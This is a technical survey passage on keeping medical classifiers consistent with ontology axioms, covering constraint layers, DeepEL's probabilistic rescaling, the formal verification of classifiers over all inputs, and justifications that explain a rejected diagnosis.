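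No label may depend on itself through a chain of rules that includes a "not". For example, under the rules "if not A, then B" and "if not B, then A", if the network predicts neither label, the output could include either one, and the rules don't determine which. When the rules meet this condition, the layer outputs the smallest set of labels that satisfies them and contains every label the network predicted on its own. It finds this set in time proportional to the number of rules.

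The final set contains all the network's own labels, so the layer can add labels but never remove one. It therefore can't enforce disjointness axioms. If the network outputs both bipolar II and a manic history, the only remedy is to drop one of them. Adding a new class, NotBipolarII, and a rule that a manic history implies it wouldn't help, because the layer would then output both BipolarII and NotBipolarII for the same patient.

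The other bipolar axiom, BipolarI ⊑ ManicHistory, does fit the format, but the adjusted scores can be misleading. If the network gives 0.8 to bipolar I and 0.2 to a manic history, the layer raises the score for manic history to 0.8. A doctor who sees both scores may take the history as support for the diagnosis, although the layer simply copied the diagnosis's score.

### Benchmark results

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz compared their model with four others on 20 hierarchical datasets, and it got the best result on 17. They measured performance by the area under a precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't depend on a threshold. Precision is the share of predicted labels that are right, and recall is the share of true labels that the model predicts. Sixteen of the datasets concern the functions of genes. Two contain medical images, and on these the model scored 0.956 and 0.927,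 against 0.950 and 0.920 for the closest competitor. It fell furthest behind on a gene dataset, where it scored 0.414 against 0.465.

They also tested three versions of the model on eight of the gene datasets. An ordinary network with the layer added after training averaged 0.244. Training through the layer averaged 0.242 with cross-entropy and 0.264 with the new loss. All three versions obey the hierarchy, so the improvement comes from the loss.

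They had no ready-made benchmark for the more general rules, so they used an algorithm to extract rules from 16 standard multi-label datasets. CCN had the best average rank on all six performance measures, against four methods whose outputs also went through the layer. But a rule extracted from data is less reliable than a medical axiom. If no patient in a dataset has disease X without disease Y, the algorithm may propose "X implies Y", even if doctors know of exceptions. The 16 comparisons therefore give little evidence about axioms that specialists write. On Medical, a dataset of texts, CCN's average precision was 0.866 and the best competitor's was 0.823. The same network with ordinary training and the layer added afterwards reached 0.868, so the special loss didn't help there on this measure.

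Giunchiglia, Lukasiewicz and two colleagues later developed CCN+, which handles propositional formulas in general, including disjointness. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) compares it with two alternatives on artificial tasks with yes-or-no outputs. One is a solver that changes as few of an ordinary network's labels as possible to satisfy the constraints. The other is a network that predicts the labels one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account, without being given the constraints. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to an ordinary network, counting a prediction as accurate only if every label is right.

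| Method | Always obeys the constraints | 80 training cases | 4,000 cases | 16,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCN+ | Yes | +0.8% | −0.6% | −1.3% |
| Solver | Yes | +5.3% | +2.9% | +1.7% |
| Label-by-label network | No | +8.4% | +6.1% | +3.9% |

The gain for CCN+ with 80 cases is smaller than its standard error. Buleshnyi and colleagues suspect that CCN+ does poorly because it corrects labels locally, one at a time, while the solver finds the nearest permitted combination. However, one of their two ways of generating correct answers uses the same nearest-repair step as the solver, so tasks made that way may favour the solver and exaggerate its lead. At the difficulty level where ordinary networks did worst, violating the constraints in about 10% of cases, the label-by-label network still violated them in about 1%. Developers who want accuracy and can tolerate a few contradictions may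 not need the axioms during training. A hospital that wants a guarantee against contradictions could run the solver on the label-by-label network's output, a combination that Buleshnyi and colleagues propose but haven't tested.

### Consistent scores that are both wrong

Suppose a healthy patient gets 0.9 for pneumonia and 0.1 for lung disease. The max layer raises the lung disease score to 0.9, so both labels are now wrong instead of one. This also removes the contradiction between the scores, so a checker that treats low scores as denials would flag the original scores but not the adjusted ones.

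The layer could instead have lowered the child's score to the parent's. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz mention this as common practice in earlier systems, and for the healthy patient it correctly gives 0.1 for both scores. But if a patient has pneumonia and the lung disease score is too low, it removes a correct diagnosis. The axiom rules out pneumonia without lung disease, but it doesn't determine whether such a patient has both or neither.

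The layer acts only when a score is wrong. If both scores were exact probabilities based on the same image, lung disease would already score at least as high as pneumonia, since every patient with pneumonia has a lung disease. During training, the correct labels show which score is wrong. For the healthy patient, the false score of 0.9 counts twice in the loss, once for each label, so training lowers it sharply. For a new patient, the correct labels aren't known yet, so they can't show which score is wrong.

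*Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (2024) introduces the term *symbol correctness* for the property that the labels a network passes to a logical layer are the true ones. The layer can't ensure this, but developers could at least record how much the layer raises each score. A jump from 0.1 to 0.9 deserves a second look, and it can't be seen from the final scores alone.

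### Adding up the possible worlds

DeepEL handles the choice between "both" and "neither" by giving each combination a probability. Its ontologies use EL with ⊥, so they can contain disjointness axioms. Longato and colleagues explain the method with handwritten digits. In their example, a classifier assigns an image probabilities of 0.35 for One, 0.2 for Four and 0.45 for Seven. The classifier was not trained to distinguish odd from even numbers, but One and Seven are odd according to the ontology, so the probability that the image shows an odd number is 0.35 + 0.45 = 0.8.

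A second image gets 0.6 for Eight and 0.4 for Three, and a recorded fact states that the two digits are both odd or both even. Each combination of readings is a possible world, and its probability is the product of the two scores. One with Eight, for instance, has 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21. That world contradicts the recorded fact, as do Seven with Eight (0.27) and Four with Three (0.08). Together the inconsistent worlds have a probability of 0.56. DeepEL sets them to 0 and divides the others by the 0.44 that remains, so that they add up to 1 again. If D is the discarded probability, each consistent world w gets

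$$P'(w) = \frac{P(w)}{1 - D}.$$

The probability of a statement is then the sum over the consistent worlds that entail it. The first digit is odd in two of these worlds, One with Three (0.14) and Seven with Three (0.18), so Odd falls from 0.8 to 0.32/0.44 ≈ 0.73. The scores for the second image change more, with Three rising from 0.4 to 0.73 and overtaking Eight.

The same calculation works for the bipolar axioms. In an invented example, one classifier gives a patient 0.3 for bipolar I, 0.6 for bipolar II and 0.1 for neither. Another classifier reads the patient's history and gives 0.7 to "at least one manic or mixed episode" and 0.3 to "none".

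| | Manic history (0.7) | None (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar I (0.3) | 0.21 | 0.09, inconsistent |
| Bipolar II (0.6) | 0.42, inconsistent | 0.18 |
| Neither (0.1) | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The probabilities of the inconsistent worlds add up to 0.51. Dividing the probabilities of the remaining worlds by their total, 0.49, gives about 0.43 for bipolar I, 0.37 for bipolar II and 0.20 for neither. The classifier scored bipolar II twice as high as bipolar I, but the adjusted scores put bipolar I first. The probability of a manic history also falls, from 0.7 to 0.57.

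In the table, "none" means that the patient has never had such an episode, and the ontology needs an axiom that makes "none" and "manic history" disjoint. If "none" only means that the notes don't mention an episode, bipolar I with "none" is consistent under the open-world reading. The discarded probability is then 0.42, and the scores become 0.52 for bipolar I and 0.31 for bipolar II. Developers therefore have to know what the people who labelled the training data meant by "none".

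If the manic history is a recorded fact about the patient rather than a classifier's prediction, it rules out every world with bipolar II. Rescaling the remaining worlds gives 0.75 for bipolar I and 0.25 for neither. When all the facts are certain, rescaling multiplies each remaining diagnosis's score by the same number, so it can't change their order. The patient whose vetoed bipolar II label was replaced by recurrent depressive disorder would therefore still get that wrong diagnosis, now with a score of 0.58 against 0.42 for bipolar I.

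Missing axioms can also lower the adjusted score of a correct diagnosis, whereas under the open-world reading they can't cause a wrong veto. Suppose someone adds an axiom that everyone with a manic or mixed history has bipolar I. This removes the world with a manic history and neither diagnosis, and the scores in the table's example become 0.50 for bipolar I, 0.43 for bipolar II and 0.07 for neither. Bipolar II gains 0.06, even though the axiom doesn't mention it. If the patient has bipolar II, the score for the correct diagnosis was too low without that axiom.

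### When the scores are not probabilities

Multiplying scores makes sense only if they are probabilities. If a classifier is calibrated, about 60% of the patients it scores at 0.6 for bipolar II have the disorder. Longato and colleagues focus on classifiers that are calibrated, or that at least output a probability distribution, and leave others to a longer paper. But a distribution only has to add up to 1, so a network can give 0.7 to one class and 0.3 to another for every patient and be badly wrong about how often each occurs.

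In the bipolar example, a fairly ordinary calibration error reverses the diagnosis. If only half of the patients with a score of 0.7 for a manic history have had a manic or mixed episode, the score should be 0.5, and the adjusted scores become 0.27 for bipolar I and 0.55 for bipolar II. Bipolar I scores higher only when the manic history score is above 2/3, so the original 0.7 was barely enough to put it ahead.

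Developers can test for this by comparing adjusted scores with confirmed diagnoses in patients whose data wasn't used to train either classifier. They should test both the original and adjusted scores, because good calibration before the adjustment doesn't guarantee good calibration afterwards.

### Two classifiers that read the same note

Longato and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that all classifications are independent, so DeepEL multiplies their scores. Two classifiers that use the same discharge letter are unlikely to be independent. If "manic" appears in the letter where the psychiatrist meant "hypomanic", both may be wrong.

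In the simplest case, two classifiers read the same letter and both give 0.7 to a manic history because of the same sentence. DeepEL multiplies their scores, so they agree on a manic history with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and on none with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. It discards the worlds in which they disagree, which makes the adjusted probability of a manic history 0.49/0.58 ≈ 0.84. A third duplicate would raise it to about 0.93. The score rises each time even though the extra classifiers add no information about the patient.

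The invented bipolar patient shows a different problem. Bipolar II and a manic history exclude each other, so their exact probabilities given the same letter could add up to at most 1. Here the scores add up to 1.3, so at least one of them is wrong, and at least 0.30 of the probability must fall on inconsistent worlds no matter how the two classifiers depend on each other. The other 0.21 of the discarded 0.51 comes from assuming independence. If the dependence between the scores left only 0.30 to discard, bipolar I and bipolar II would tie at 0.43. Bipolar I's narrow lead thus comes from the independence assumption, which was made to keep the calculation simple.

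Classifiers with separate data avoid the double counting, but the simple product can still be wrong. Say the diagnostic classifier uses a questionnaire x₁ and the history classifier uses old hospital records x₂. Both are calibrated, the questionnaire depends only on the diagnosis, and the records depend only on the history. By Bayes' rule, the probability of diagnosis d together with history e is then proportional to

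$$P(d \mid x_1)\; P(e \mid x_2)\; \frac{P(d, e)}{P(d)\,P(e)}.$$

The fraction measures how much more often d and e occur together among the clinic's patients than they would by chance. DeepEL's calculation in effect sets it to 0 for inconsistent worlds and 1 for all others. Suppose 20% of a clinic's patients have bipolar I, 20% have bipolar II, and the patients with bipolar I are the only ones who have had a manic or mixed episode. The fraction is then 5 for bipolar I with a manic history and 1.25 for bipolar II without one. With the same classifier scores as before, the result for bipolar I is 0.80 instead of 0.43. A manic history is rare in this clinic, so a score of 0.7 for one is strong evidence of bipolar I, and the simple product does not account for most of that evidence.

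Assuming independence can also cause problems during training. A common training method penalises a network for the probability it gives to impossible combinations. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) give the example of a traffic light that can't be red and green at once. If a network scores the two lights independently, the probability it gives to both being on is the product of their scores, which is 0 only if one of the scores is 0. The penalty therefore pushes the network to become certain that one of the lights is off, even without any evidence about which one. Van Krieken and colleagues prove more generally that a network with independent outputs can fully satisfy a constraint only by being certain about enough of the outputs to guarantee it.

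A network with separate outputs might correctly give a patient 0.45 for bipolar I and 0.40 for bipolar II. The penalty would lower both scores, the smaller one faster, and would disappear only when one of them reached 0. DeepEL avoids this within a single classifier because "bipolar I", "bipolar II" and "neither" are alternatives that share one distribution. It still treats separate classifiers as independent. Longato and colleagues point out that developers can also use the system to train those classifiers.

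Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Faronius and Dos Martires argued in 2025 that the 2024 analysis doesn't reflect typical uses of such systems. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues replied that the critics' test problem contained no reasoning shortcuts, which are ways to satisfy the constraints using concepts whose meanings don't match their names. They also granted that independent scores can express the truth when the input fully determines it. Such scores can fail when part of the input is hidden, as when something blocks a self-driving car's view, and a patient's record with missing years is closer to that case.

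A partial remedy is available for DeepEL because it runs on DeepProbLog, a logic programming language with neural networks and probabilities. Van Krieken and colleagues note that programmers can represent dependence in such languages by adding variables. For the discharge letter, the added variable could be "the letter is misleading", which would affect both classifiers' outputs. Someone would then have to estimate how often letters are misleading and how misleading letters change each classifier's output.

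### Reporting the discarded probability

After rescaling, the scores add up to 1 whether DeepEL has discarded 2% of the probability or 98%. Suppose one classifier gives 0.98 to bipolar II and 0.02 to bipolar I, and the other gives 0.999 to a manic history. Nearly all the probability falls on bipolar II with a manic history, which is inconsistent, so DeepEL discards it. The remaining 2% is mostly bipolar I with a manic history, so bipolar I ends up at 0.95. The classifiers' high-confidence outputs contradict each other, perhaps because someone attached another patient's letter to the record or because an axiom is false, but a doctor who sees only the 0.95 will think the system is confident.

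The system should therefore show the discarded probability next to the scores: bipolar I 0.43, bipolar II 0.37, neither 0.20, discarded 0.51. If the patient's recorded facts already contradict the ontology, every world is inconsistent and the formula divides by zero. The software needs to test the record for consistency first, as with a veto.

A fixed limit on the discarded probability wouldn't work well as an alarm. The digit example discards 0.56 although nothing has gone wrong, because both classifiers are unsure. It is more useful to compare the discarded probability with the amount usually discarded for the same classifiers. Developers can also look for patterns across patients. If an ontology wrongly implies that nobody has situs inversus, the adjustment will discard at least 0.95 of the probability each time a classifier gives this diagnosis 0.95, and a series of such cases points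 to the false axiom.

A small discarded probability is weaker evidence that the classifiers are right, because classifiers that make the same mistake agree with each other. Suppose both classifiers misread the same "hypomanic" as "manic", and the scores are 0.7 for bipolar I, 0.2 for bipolar II, 0.1 for neither and 0.8 for a manic history. DeepEL discards a probability of only 0.30, less than for the first bipolar patient, and raises the score for the wrong diagnosis, bipolar I, from 0.7 to 0.8.

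## Checking a classifier over every possible input

Vetoes and score adjustments happen after a patient's data arrives. Developers can also look for contradictions before anyone uses the classifier, by searching all its possible inputs for one that leads to contradictory labels. If they prove that no such input exists, nobody needs to check individual patients' labels against the axioms the proof covers. The proof applies to only one version of the classifier, so developers need a new proof each time they retrain it.

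Researchers call both kinds of check "verification". *A Verifiable Framework for Brain Tumor Classification* describes a system that encodes rules about brain scans as logical formulas and tests each prediction against them. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) describes software that tests whether the diagnoses in a radiology report follow from the report's findings. Either system can pass the output for one patient and still find a contradiction in the output for another.

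A proof about all inputs has the form

$$\text{for every input } x:\quad P(x) \Rightarrow Q(c(x)),$$

where c is the classifier, P describes the inputs of interest and Q is a property that the outputs should have. As Bollig points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), it is extremely hard to write down a Q that means "the label is right". Anyone who could define exactly which pictures show a dog would probably not need a neural network to recognise one. "Never outputs pneumonia without lung disease" is much easier to write down. A constraint layer guarantees that property for every input by construction, so the search is mainly useful for classifiers without such a layer, or for several classifiers that different teams trained separately.

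### A knowledge base made of classifiers

*Foundations of Formal Reasoning over Knowledge Bases Combining Symbolic and Sub-Symbolic Knowledge* (Cima, Console and Papi, 2026) proposes a way to reason about all inputs at once. It defines a *hybrid knowledge base*, which consists of an ontology and one classifier for each term in the ontology. The classifier for a class such as "diabetic" reads one patient's attributes and answers yes or no, while the classifier for a role such as "can donate blood to" reads the attributes of two patients.

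An interpretation of the knowledge base consists of a possible situation, as in an ordinary consistency test, and a function that links each possible input to the real entities it describes. An input may describe several patients who share the same attribute values, and it describes nobody if no one has those values. No two inputs describe the same individual.

In a model, all the axioms hold and each class contains exactly the inputs that its classifier answers "yes" for. A "no" therefore means that the input is outside the class, so an input that gets "yes" for pneumonia and "no" for lung disease violates the axiom Pneumonia ⊑ LungDisease.

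Requiring one classifier per term affects what such a check can prove. The bipolar II axiom, for example, concerns a patient's history. If the classifiers' only input is a questionnaire about current symptoms, the knowledge base needs a classifier that predicts ManicHistory from the same questionnaire, and the check compares two predictions. To compare the diagnosis with the recorded history instead, developers have to make the history one of the attributes. The ManicHistory classifier can then simply return that attribute's value.

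### An example with 243 inputs

Cima and colleagues illustrate the idea with five attributes, each coded 0, 1 or 2, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible inputs. The attributes are age, body mass index (bmi), the number of ABO blood-group antigens (ant), blood glucose (a1c) and haemoglobin (hb). For ant, 0 means blood type O, 1 means A or B, and 2 means AB. Three of the classifiers use these formulas, which are made up and have no medical basis:

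- diabetic if bmi + ant ≥ 3
- male if 3·bmi + hb ≥ 5
- pregnant if −bmi + ½·ant + a1c ≥ 5/2

The ontology has one axiom, Pregnant ⊑ ¬Male, which means that no pregnant patient is male. An input violates it only if it satisfies both the pregnancy formula and the male formula. In the pregnancy formula, ½·ant and a1c add up to at most 1 + 2 = 3, so bmi can be at most ½ and must be 0. In the male formula, hb is at most 2, so 3·bmi must be at least 3 and bmi at least 1. No input can meet both conditions, so none of the 243 inputs violates the axiom, and there is no need to check them one by one.

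Lowering the constant in the pregnancy formula slightly, from 5/2 to 2, breaks the guarantee, because an input labelled pregnant can then have bmi as high as 1. An input with bmi = 1 is labelled pregnant only if ant and a1c are both 2, and male only if hb is 2. Age appears in neither formula, so exactly three inputs get both labels, one for each age group.

| Constant in the pregnancy formula | Labelled pregnant | Labelled male | Labelled both |
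|---|---|---|---|
| 5/2 | 18 | 108 | 0 |
| 2 | 45 | 108 | 3 |

The original formulas still have faults despite the proof. They label 6 inputs from the oldest age group as pregnant, and they never label anyone with a low BMI as male. Adding an axiom that nobody in the oldest group is pregnant would expose the first fault. The second involves no contradiction, so even a complete search of the inputs can't find it unless someone writes an axiom about it.

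### Patients whom the model leaves out

The three contradictory inputs describe people with a medium body mass index, type AB blood, high glucose and high haemoglobin. If such a person existed, the classifiers would place them in both Pregnant and Male, and the axiom would be false. Every model therefore links these inputs to nobody. Cima and colleagues call this discarding an input. *Formal Reasoning with Learned Predicates*, a July 2026 summary by Cima, Console and Papi, describes a discarded input as an infeasible combination of values.

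A model can also discard more inputs than it has to, or even all of them, in which case the axiom holds only because there are no patients. To keep as much information as possible, Cima and colleagues use *minimally discarding models*. A model is minimally discarding if no other model discards only some of the inputs that it discards and no others. Sometimes even these models discard every input, as in their example about university staff, where each of the four possible inputs violates an axiom.

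Discarding bad inputs is reasonable for someone who wants to query the classifiers. If every input had to describe someone, three bad inputs would leave the knowledge base without a model, and it would then entail every statement about the other 240. Some inputs are also impossible, such as a newborn with four past pregnancies, so the labels a classifier gives them don't matter. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that a specification should cover only inputs that the network will encounter in operation. They add that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of those inputs.

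A patient could, however, have both type AB blood and high glucose. The only reason to think that nobody does is that two classifiers gave incompatible answers, and a mistake by one of them would explain that just as well. In this example, a mistake is the cause, because the contradiction appeared when someone changed a constant.

The framework can't support that conclusion, because it treats the classifiers as exact and Cima and colleagues assume, "as usual", that the ontology is "flawless and error-free". They show that, when every attribute has finitely many values, minimally discarding models correspond to repairs of a set of facts, each recording only that a given input describes someone. These repairs can remove a contradiction only by removing the patient, whereas the repairs in the bipolar example could drop an old diagnosis and keep the patient.

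The loss also affects labels that are not involved in the contradiction. The diabetes formula accepts 81 inputs, including all three contradictory ones, so a query for diabetic patients returns only 78. A hospital that used this query to invite people for eye screening would miss every patient with one of those three inputs. If an axiom has exceptions, the query can miss patients even when all their labels are right. For instance, a transgender man whose record lists him as male can be pregnant.

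Developers can find the contradictory inputs by deleting the axiom from the ontology and querying for patients who are both pregnant and male. The query then returns exactly the three inputs, and the developers can decide, for each one, whether to correct a classifier or accept that no such patient exists. With the axiom in place, the same query returns nothing, however bad the classifiers are, because every model excludes those inputs.

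### Contradictions between two patients

Axioms about pairs of patients can leave a choice about what to discard, unlike axioms about a single patient's labels. For example, Cima and colleagues add an axiom that compatible blood donors must have compatible blood types. If the classifiers accept a and b as compatible donors but reject their blood types as compatible, discarding either a or b removes the violation. There are then at least two minimally discarding models, and the knowledge base provides no basis for choosing between them.

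Their main solution, the cautious method, accepts an answer only if every minimally discarding model supports it. The alternative, named "When In Doubt Throw It Out", first discards every input that any of these models discards, then answers the query from the rest. Papi's *Integrating and Reasoning with Data-Induced Information* gives an example in which the two methods differ. A third patient, c, can donate to both a and b, and the query is for patients who can donate to someone. The cautious method returns c because each model discards only one of a and b, which leaves the other as a recipient. The alternative discards both a and b, so it doesn't return c.

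The cautious method partly answers the objection about real patients, because the system never arbitrarily chooses which of two people to treat as nonexistent. It doesn't help with the three pregnant-and-male inputs, because every model discards them.

The cautious method can also return very few answers. In the blood-donor example, with the original pregnancy formula, the donor classifier accepts a pair (a, b) if ant + a1c is at least 1 higher for b than for a. The blood-type classifier accepts the pair if b has no more antigens than a. These made-up formulas often conflict, so a great many pairs violate the new axiom. One minimally discarding model keeps only the 81 inputs with type O blood, and another keeps only the 81 with type AB. No input belongs to both models, so the cautious method returns no patient for any query, including "who is diabetic?". It would be a serious mistake to read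 the empty list as "nobody is diabetic".

### How hard the search is

A computer can check 243 inputs almost instantly, but 30 yes-or-no attributes give more than a billion inputs, and 100 give more than 10³⁰. A faster method would have to reason about many inputs together, as in the argument about bmi. Cima and colleagues study how hard that is in the worst case for multi-layer perceptrons, which are basic neural networks whose inner layers compute weighted sums and replace negative results with 0. They keep the ontology and the query fixed and measure how the work grows with the size of the networks.

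| Question | Axioms about classes only | Axioms about pairs as well |
|---|---|---|
| Does at least one input survive? | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is this a cautious answer? | NP-complete | coNEXPTIME-complete |
| Is this an answer from inputs that no minimally discarding model discards? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The question in the first row is called *non-trivial consistency*. A computer can quickly check a proposed input by running the classifiers on it and comparing their labels with the axioms, but finding an input whose labels satisfy the axioms is hard. "NP-complete" means that the problem is among the hardest of those whose proposed solutions are quick to check, and every known method for such problems can take exponential time in the worst case. The question is a weak test of a classifier, because the answer is yes even if 242 of the 243 inputs are contradictory.

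Checking that a network's outputs stay within given limits for a whole range of inputs is co-NP-complete, according to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026). One violating input is enough to disprove the property, but no known kind of proof that no such input exists is always short and quick to check.

Cautious answers are much harder to compute when axioms concern pairs. To show that something is not a cautious answer, a program may have to describe an entire model in which that answer fails, including which inputs the model discards. With 30 yes-or-no attributes, this description can have over a billion entries. It has been proven that no method solves coNEXPTIME-complete problems quickly in every case, whereas for NP-complete problems this is only widely believed.

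The "throw it out" method avoids the long description, because a program can test each input separately to see whether any minimally discarding model discards it. Its complexity class, Σ₂ᵖ, is one level above NP and probably harder. If the axioms don't mention pairs, both methods are NP-complete. They also give the same answers, because every minimally discarding model then discards exactly the inputs that contradict an axiom by themselves. An ontology without pairs in its axioms can still contain all the subclass and disjointness axioms between diagnoses that a simple check of labels needs.

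### Running the search with existing software

These are worst-case results, and software may handle many real networks faster. Papi has built early versions of the framework with general-purpose solvers. The version that allows axioms about pairs handles moderate-sized datasets but slows down as the number of attributes or values per attribute grows. The version without such axioms handles much larger datasets. In Papi's preliminary tests, Marabou, a tool for verifying neural networks, was considerably faster than the general-purpose solver Z3, though Papi gives no running times.

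Marabou is one of more than a dozen such tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report how seven of them performed on 25 sets of problems and call neural network verification an open problem. A tool scored 10 points for a correct result, −150 for a wrong one and 0 if it ran out of time. A hospital should expect that some checks will also run out of time, with the tool neither finding a contradiction nor proving that there is none.

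According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the standard formats for these tools can refer to only one network at a time, but a medical disjointness axiom may involve two separately trained classifiers. Developers can get around this by joining the two networks into one with two outputs.

Another difficulty is that coded attributes can produce false alarms. The tools work with continuous numbers, and listing every permitted value separately makes the search much slower, so developers usually let a yes-or-no attribute take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose someone keeps the original pregnancy formula, lowers the constant in the male formula from 5 to 3.5, and lets each attribute take any value from 0 to 2. Both formulas then accept an input with bmi = 0.5 and ant, a1c and hb all equal to 2. This is a false alarm because bmi is always coded 0, 1 or 2, and none of the 243 real inputs is contradictory.

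Rounding can cause errors in the other direction. Many tools model a network's calculations with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds them. Cordeiro and colleagues cite research that found contradictions in networks that such tools had certified as safe. Inputs close to a threshold are the most vulnerable. With the constant lowered to 2, the three contradictory inputs reach both thresholds exactly, so in a network whose calculations needed rounding, a small error could determine whether the contradiction occurs.

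## Explaining why a diagnosis was rejected

When a reasoner finds that the ontology O, the patient facts F and a proposed diagnosis d are inconsistent, a doctor still doesn't know which statements conflict. A large ontology may contain hundreds of thousands of them. A justification is a minimal set of statements that is enough to produce the contradiction, so the doctor has only a few to check.

A justification for an entailed statement is a set of axioms and facts that entails the statement, where removing any member breaks the entailment. A statement can have several justifications of different sizes. In one of Glimm and Kazakov's examples, a statement has three justifications, one with a single axiom and two with two axioms each.

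### Finding one justification

The simplest method tests the statements one at a time. The program removes a statement, runs the reasoner on the rest, and puts the statement back only if the contradiction disappears.

Take patient 12 from Kim and Wang's study, who has bipolar I but got the label bipolar II from GPT-4o. With two axioms, two facts and the label, the method runs as follows:

| Statement removed | Contradiction without it? | Result |
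|---|---|---|
| BipolarI ⊑ ManicHistory | Remains | Leave out |
| BipolarII ⊓ ManicHistory ⊑ ⊥ | Disappears | Put back |
| HypomanicHistory(p) | Remains | Leave out |
| ManicHistory(p) | Disappears | Put back |
| BipolarII(p) | Disappears | Put back |

The justification is the three statements the program put back: the proposed diagnosis, the recorded episode and the axiom that nobody with bipolar II has had a manic or mixed episode.

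The program doesn't need to test these three again after removing other statements. If a set is consistent without ManicHistory(p), removing more statements can't make it inconsistent, so ManicHistory(p) remains necessary. The method therefore takes n reasoner calls for n statements. For a veto, it can skip the call that tests d. The checker has already found O and F consistent without d, so d must belong to every justification.

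Testing 400,000 statements one at a time, at a tenth of a second per call, would take about 11 hours. Binary search is much faster. The program puts the statements in a fixed order and finds the shortest inconsistent stretch that begins at the start of the list, which takes about 19 calls. The last statement in that stretch belongs to a justification. The program keeps it and searches the earlier statements for the next member in the same way. A justification with three members takes about 60 calls.

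### Finding the others

A veto can have several justifications. Suppose five hospital letters each record a manic episode. One axiom places anyone with such a record in ManicHistory, and another rules out the diagnosis for anyone in that class. Each letter, together with the diagnosis and the two axioms, forms a separate justification. Any one letter is enough to produce the contradiction, so resolving it requires withdrawing the diagnosis, one of the axioms or all five letters. The extra letters don't make the reasoner's proof any stronger, but a doctor may reasonably find five letters more convincing than one, unless the later letters copied the episode from the first.

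Any other justification must lack at least one statement from the first. The program therefore removes one of the first justification's statements from the full set and tests what is left. If that is still inconsistent, it runs the basic method again to get a new justification. It repeats this for every statement in every justification it finds, which produces a tree of removals. A branch ends when the remaining statements are consistent. Glimm and Kazakov prove that the complete tree contains every justification.

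A rejection can have too many justifications to list. Suppose a diagnosis is ten subclass links below a class that the patient's record rules out, and two merged terminologies each supply their own axiom for every link. A justification needs one of the two axioms at each link, so the rejection has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 justifications. With 20 links, it has over a million.

The tree can also have many more nodes than there are justifications, because different branches find the same ones. Glimm and Kazakov describe an alternative using a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. At each step the solver returns a set of statements that must lead to either a new justification or a new minimal way to remove the contradiction. In one of their examples, 40 axioms give 400 justifications. The tree has more than a million nodes, while the alternative needs 403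 calls to the solver. Each call can be slow in the worst case, but SAT solvers are very efficient in practice.

### Deciding which statement is false

At least one of the three statements about patient 12 is false, but logic doesn't determine which. The clinician has to check whether the prediction, the record or the rule is wrong. Here the prediction is wrong. If a program had misread "mother treated for mania" as a fact about the patient, the justification would look the same, but the record would be wrong. In the situs inversus example, the rule was wrong.

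The diagnosis belongs to every justification, so withdrawing it always removes the contradiction, and people may be tempted to blame the classifier every time. A false axiom is the most serious of the three errors because it also affects other patients. If clinicians repeatedly find that vetoes involving a particular axiom were mistaken, the ontology's maintainers should review that axiom.

How easily a clinician can check the justification also depends on how detailed the patient facts are. If whoever translated patient 12's record recognised the manic episode from the current symptoms and entered ManicHistory(p), the justification contains a claim that the clinician won't find in the history. If the ontology derives the episode instead, the justification contains the symptoms, their duration and the ICD-11 criterion, and the clinician can compare each with the notes.

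Longer justifications are harder to follow because they list statements without showing how they combine. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes an early solution by McGuinness and Borgida for CLASSIC, a description logic system. They attached an explanation to every inference the reasoner could make, so software could assemble the explanations into a step-by-step account.

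### What a justification leaves unexplained

A doctor might want to know why the checker rejected bipolar II, why bipolar I follows from the diagnostic criteria, or why the network output bipolar II. Justifications can answer the first two questions but not the last.

Suppose O also contains an axiom that everyone with a manic or mixed history has bipolar I. Then O and F entail BipolarI(p). The justification consists of that axiom and ManicHistory(p), and does not depend on the network's output.

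Two networks could both give patient 12 the label bipolar II, one because of the symptoms and the other because it has learned that letters from this patient's clinic usually concern patients with bipolar II. The checker would veto both outputs with the same justification, because the justification contains the label but nothing about how the network arrived at it. A developer would want to know the difference, since the second network will probably do badly at other hospitals.

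Even when a justification can answer a question, it may leave out what the person asking wants to know. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) notes that people who ask "why" usually have a contrast in mind. A doctor who asks why the patient has bipolar I may mean "rather than bipolar II", but the justification for bipolar I doesn't mention bipolar II. A better answer would add the axiom that excludes bipolar II.

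*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) prompts models that accept images and text to classify an image and explain the label with description logic axioms. A reasoner can check whether the label follows from those axioms, but the model may have chosen the label for other reasons, so the axioms don't reliably explain its output.

### Explaining the classifier in the ontology's terms

Croce, Cima and colleagues (2020), in *Ontology-based explanation of classifiers*, proposed explaining a classifier's behaviour with the concepts of its field. Papi, Cima and colleagues, in *Semantic Explanations of Classifiers through the Ontology-Based Data Management Paradigm*, turn this into a formal definition. Developers first write a mapping that translates input values into ontology terms. A formula in those terms explains the classifier's output for a patient if it meets two conditions:

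- The mapping and the ontology entail that the patient satisfies the formula.
- The classifier gives the same output for every input that they entail satisfies it.

An explanation is among the best if no other explanation covers all the same inputs and more.

The made-up classifiers with 243 possible inputs show why this is useful. One of them labels a patient male if 3·bmi + hb ≥ 5. Suppose the mapping translates bmi = 2 into HighBodyMass. Every input with bmi = 2 gets the label, because 3·2 alone exceeds 5, so "high body mass" explains the label. A doctor would see that this is a bad reason, but the search for contradictions missed it.

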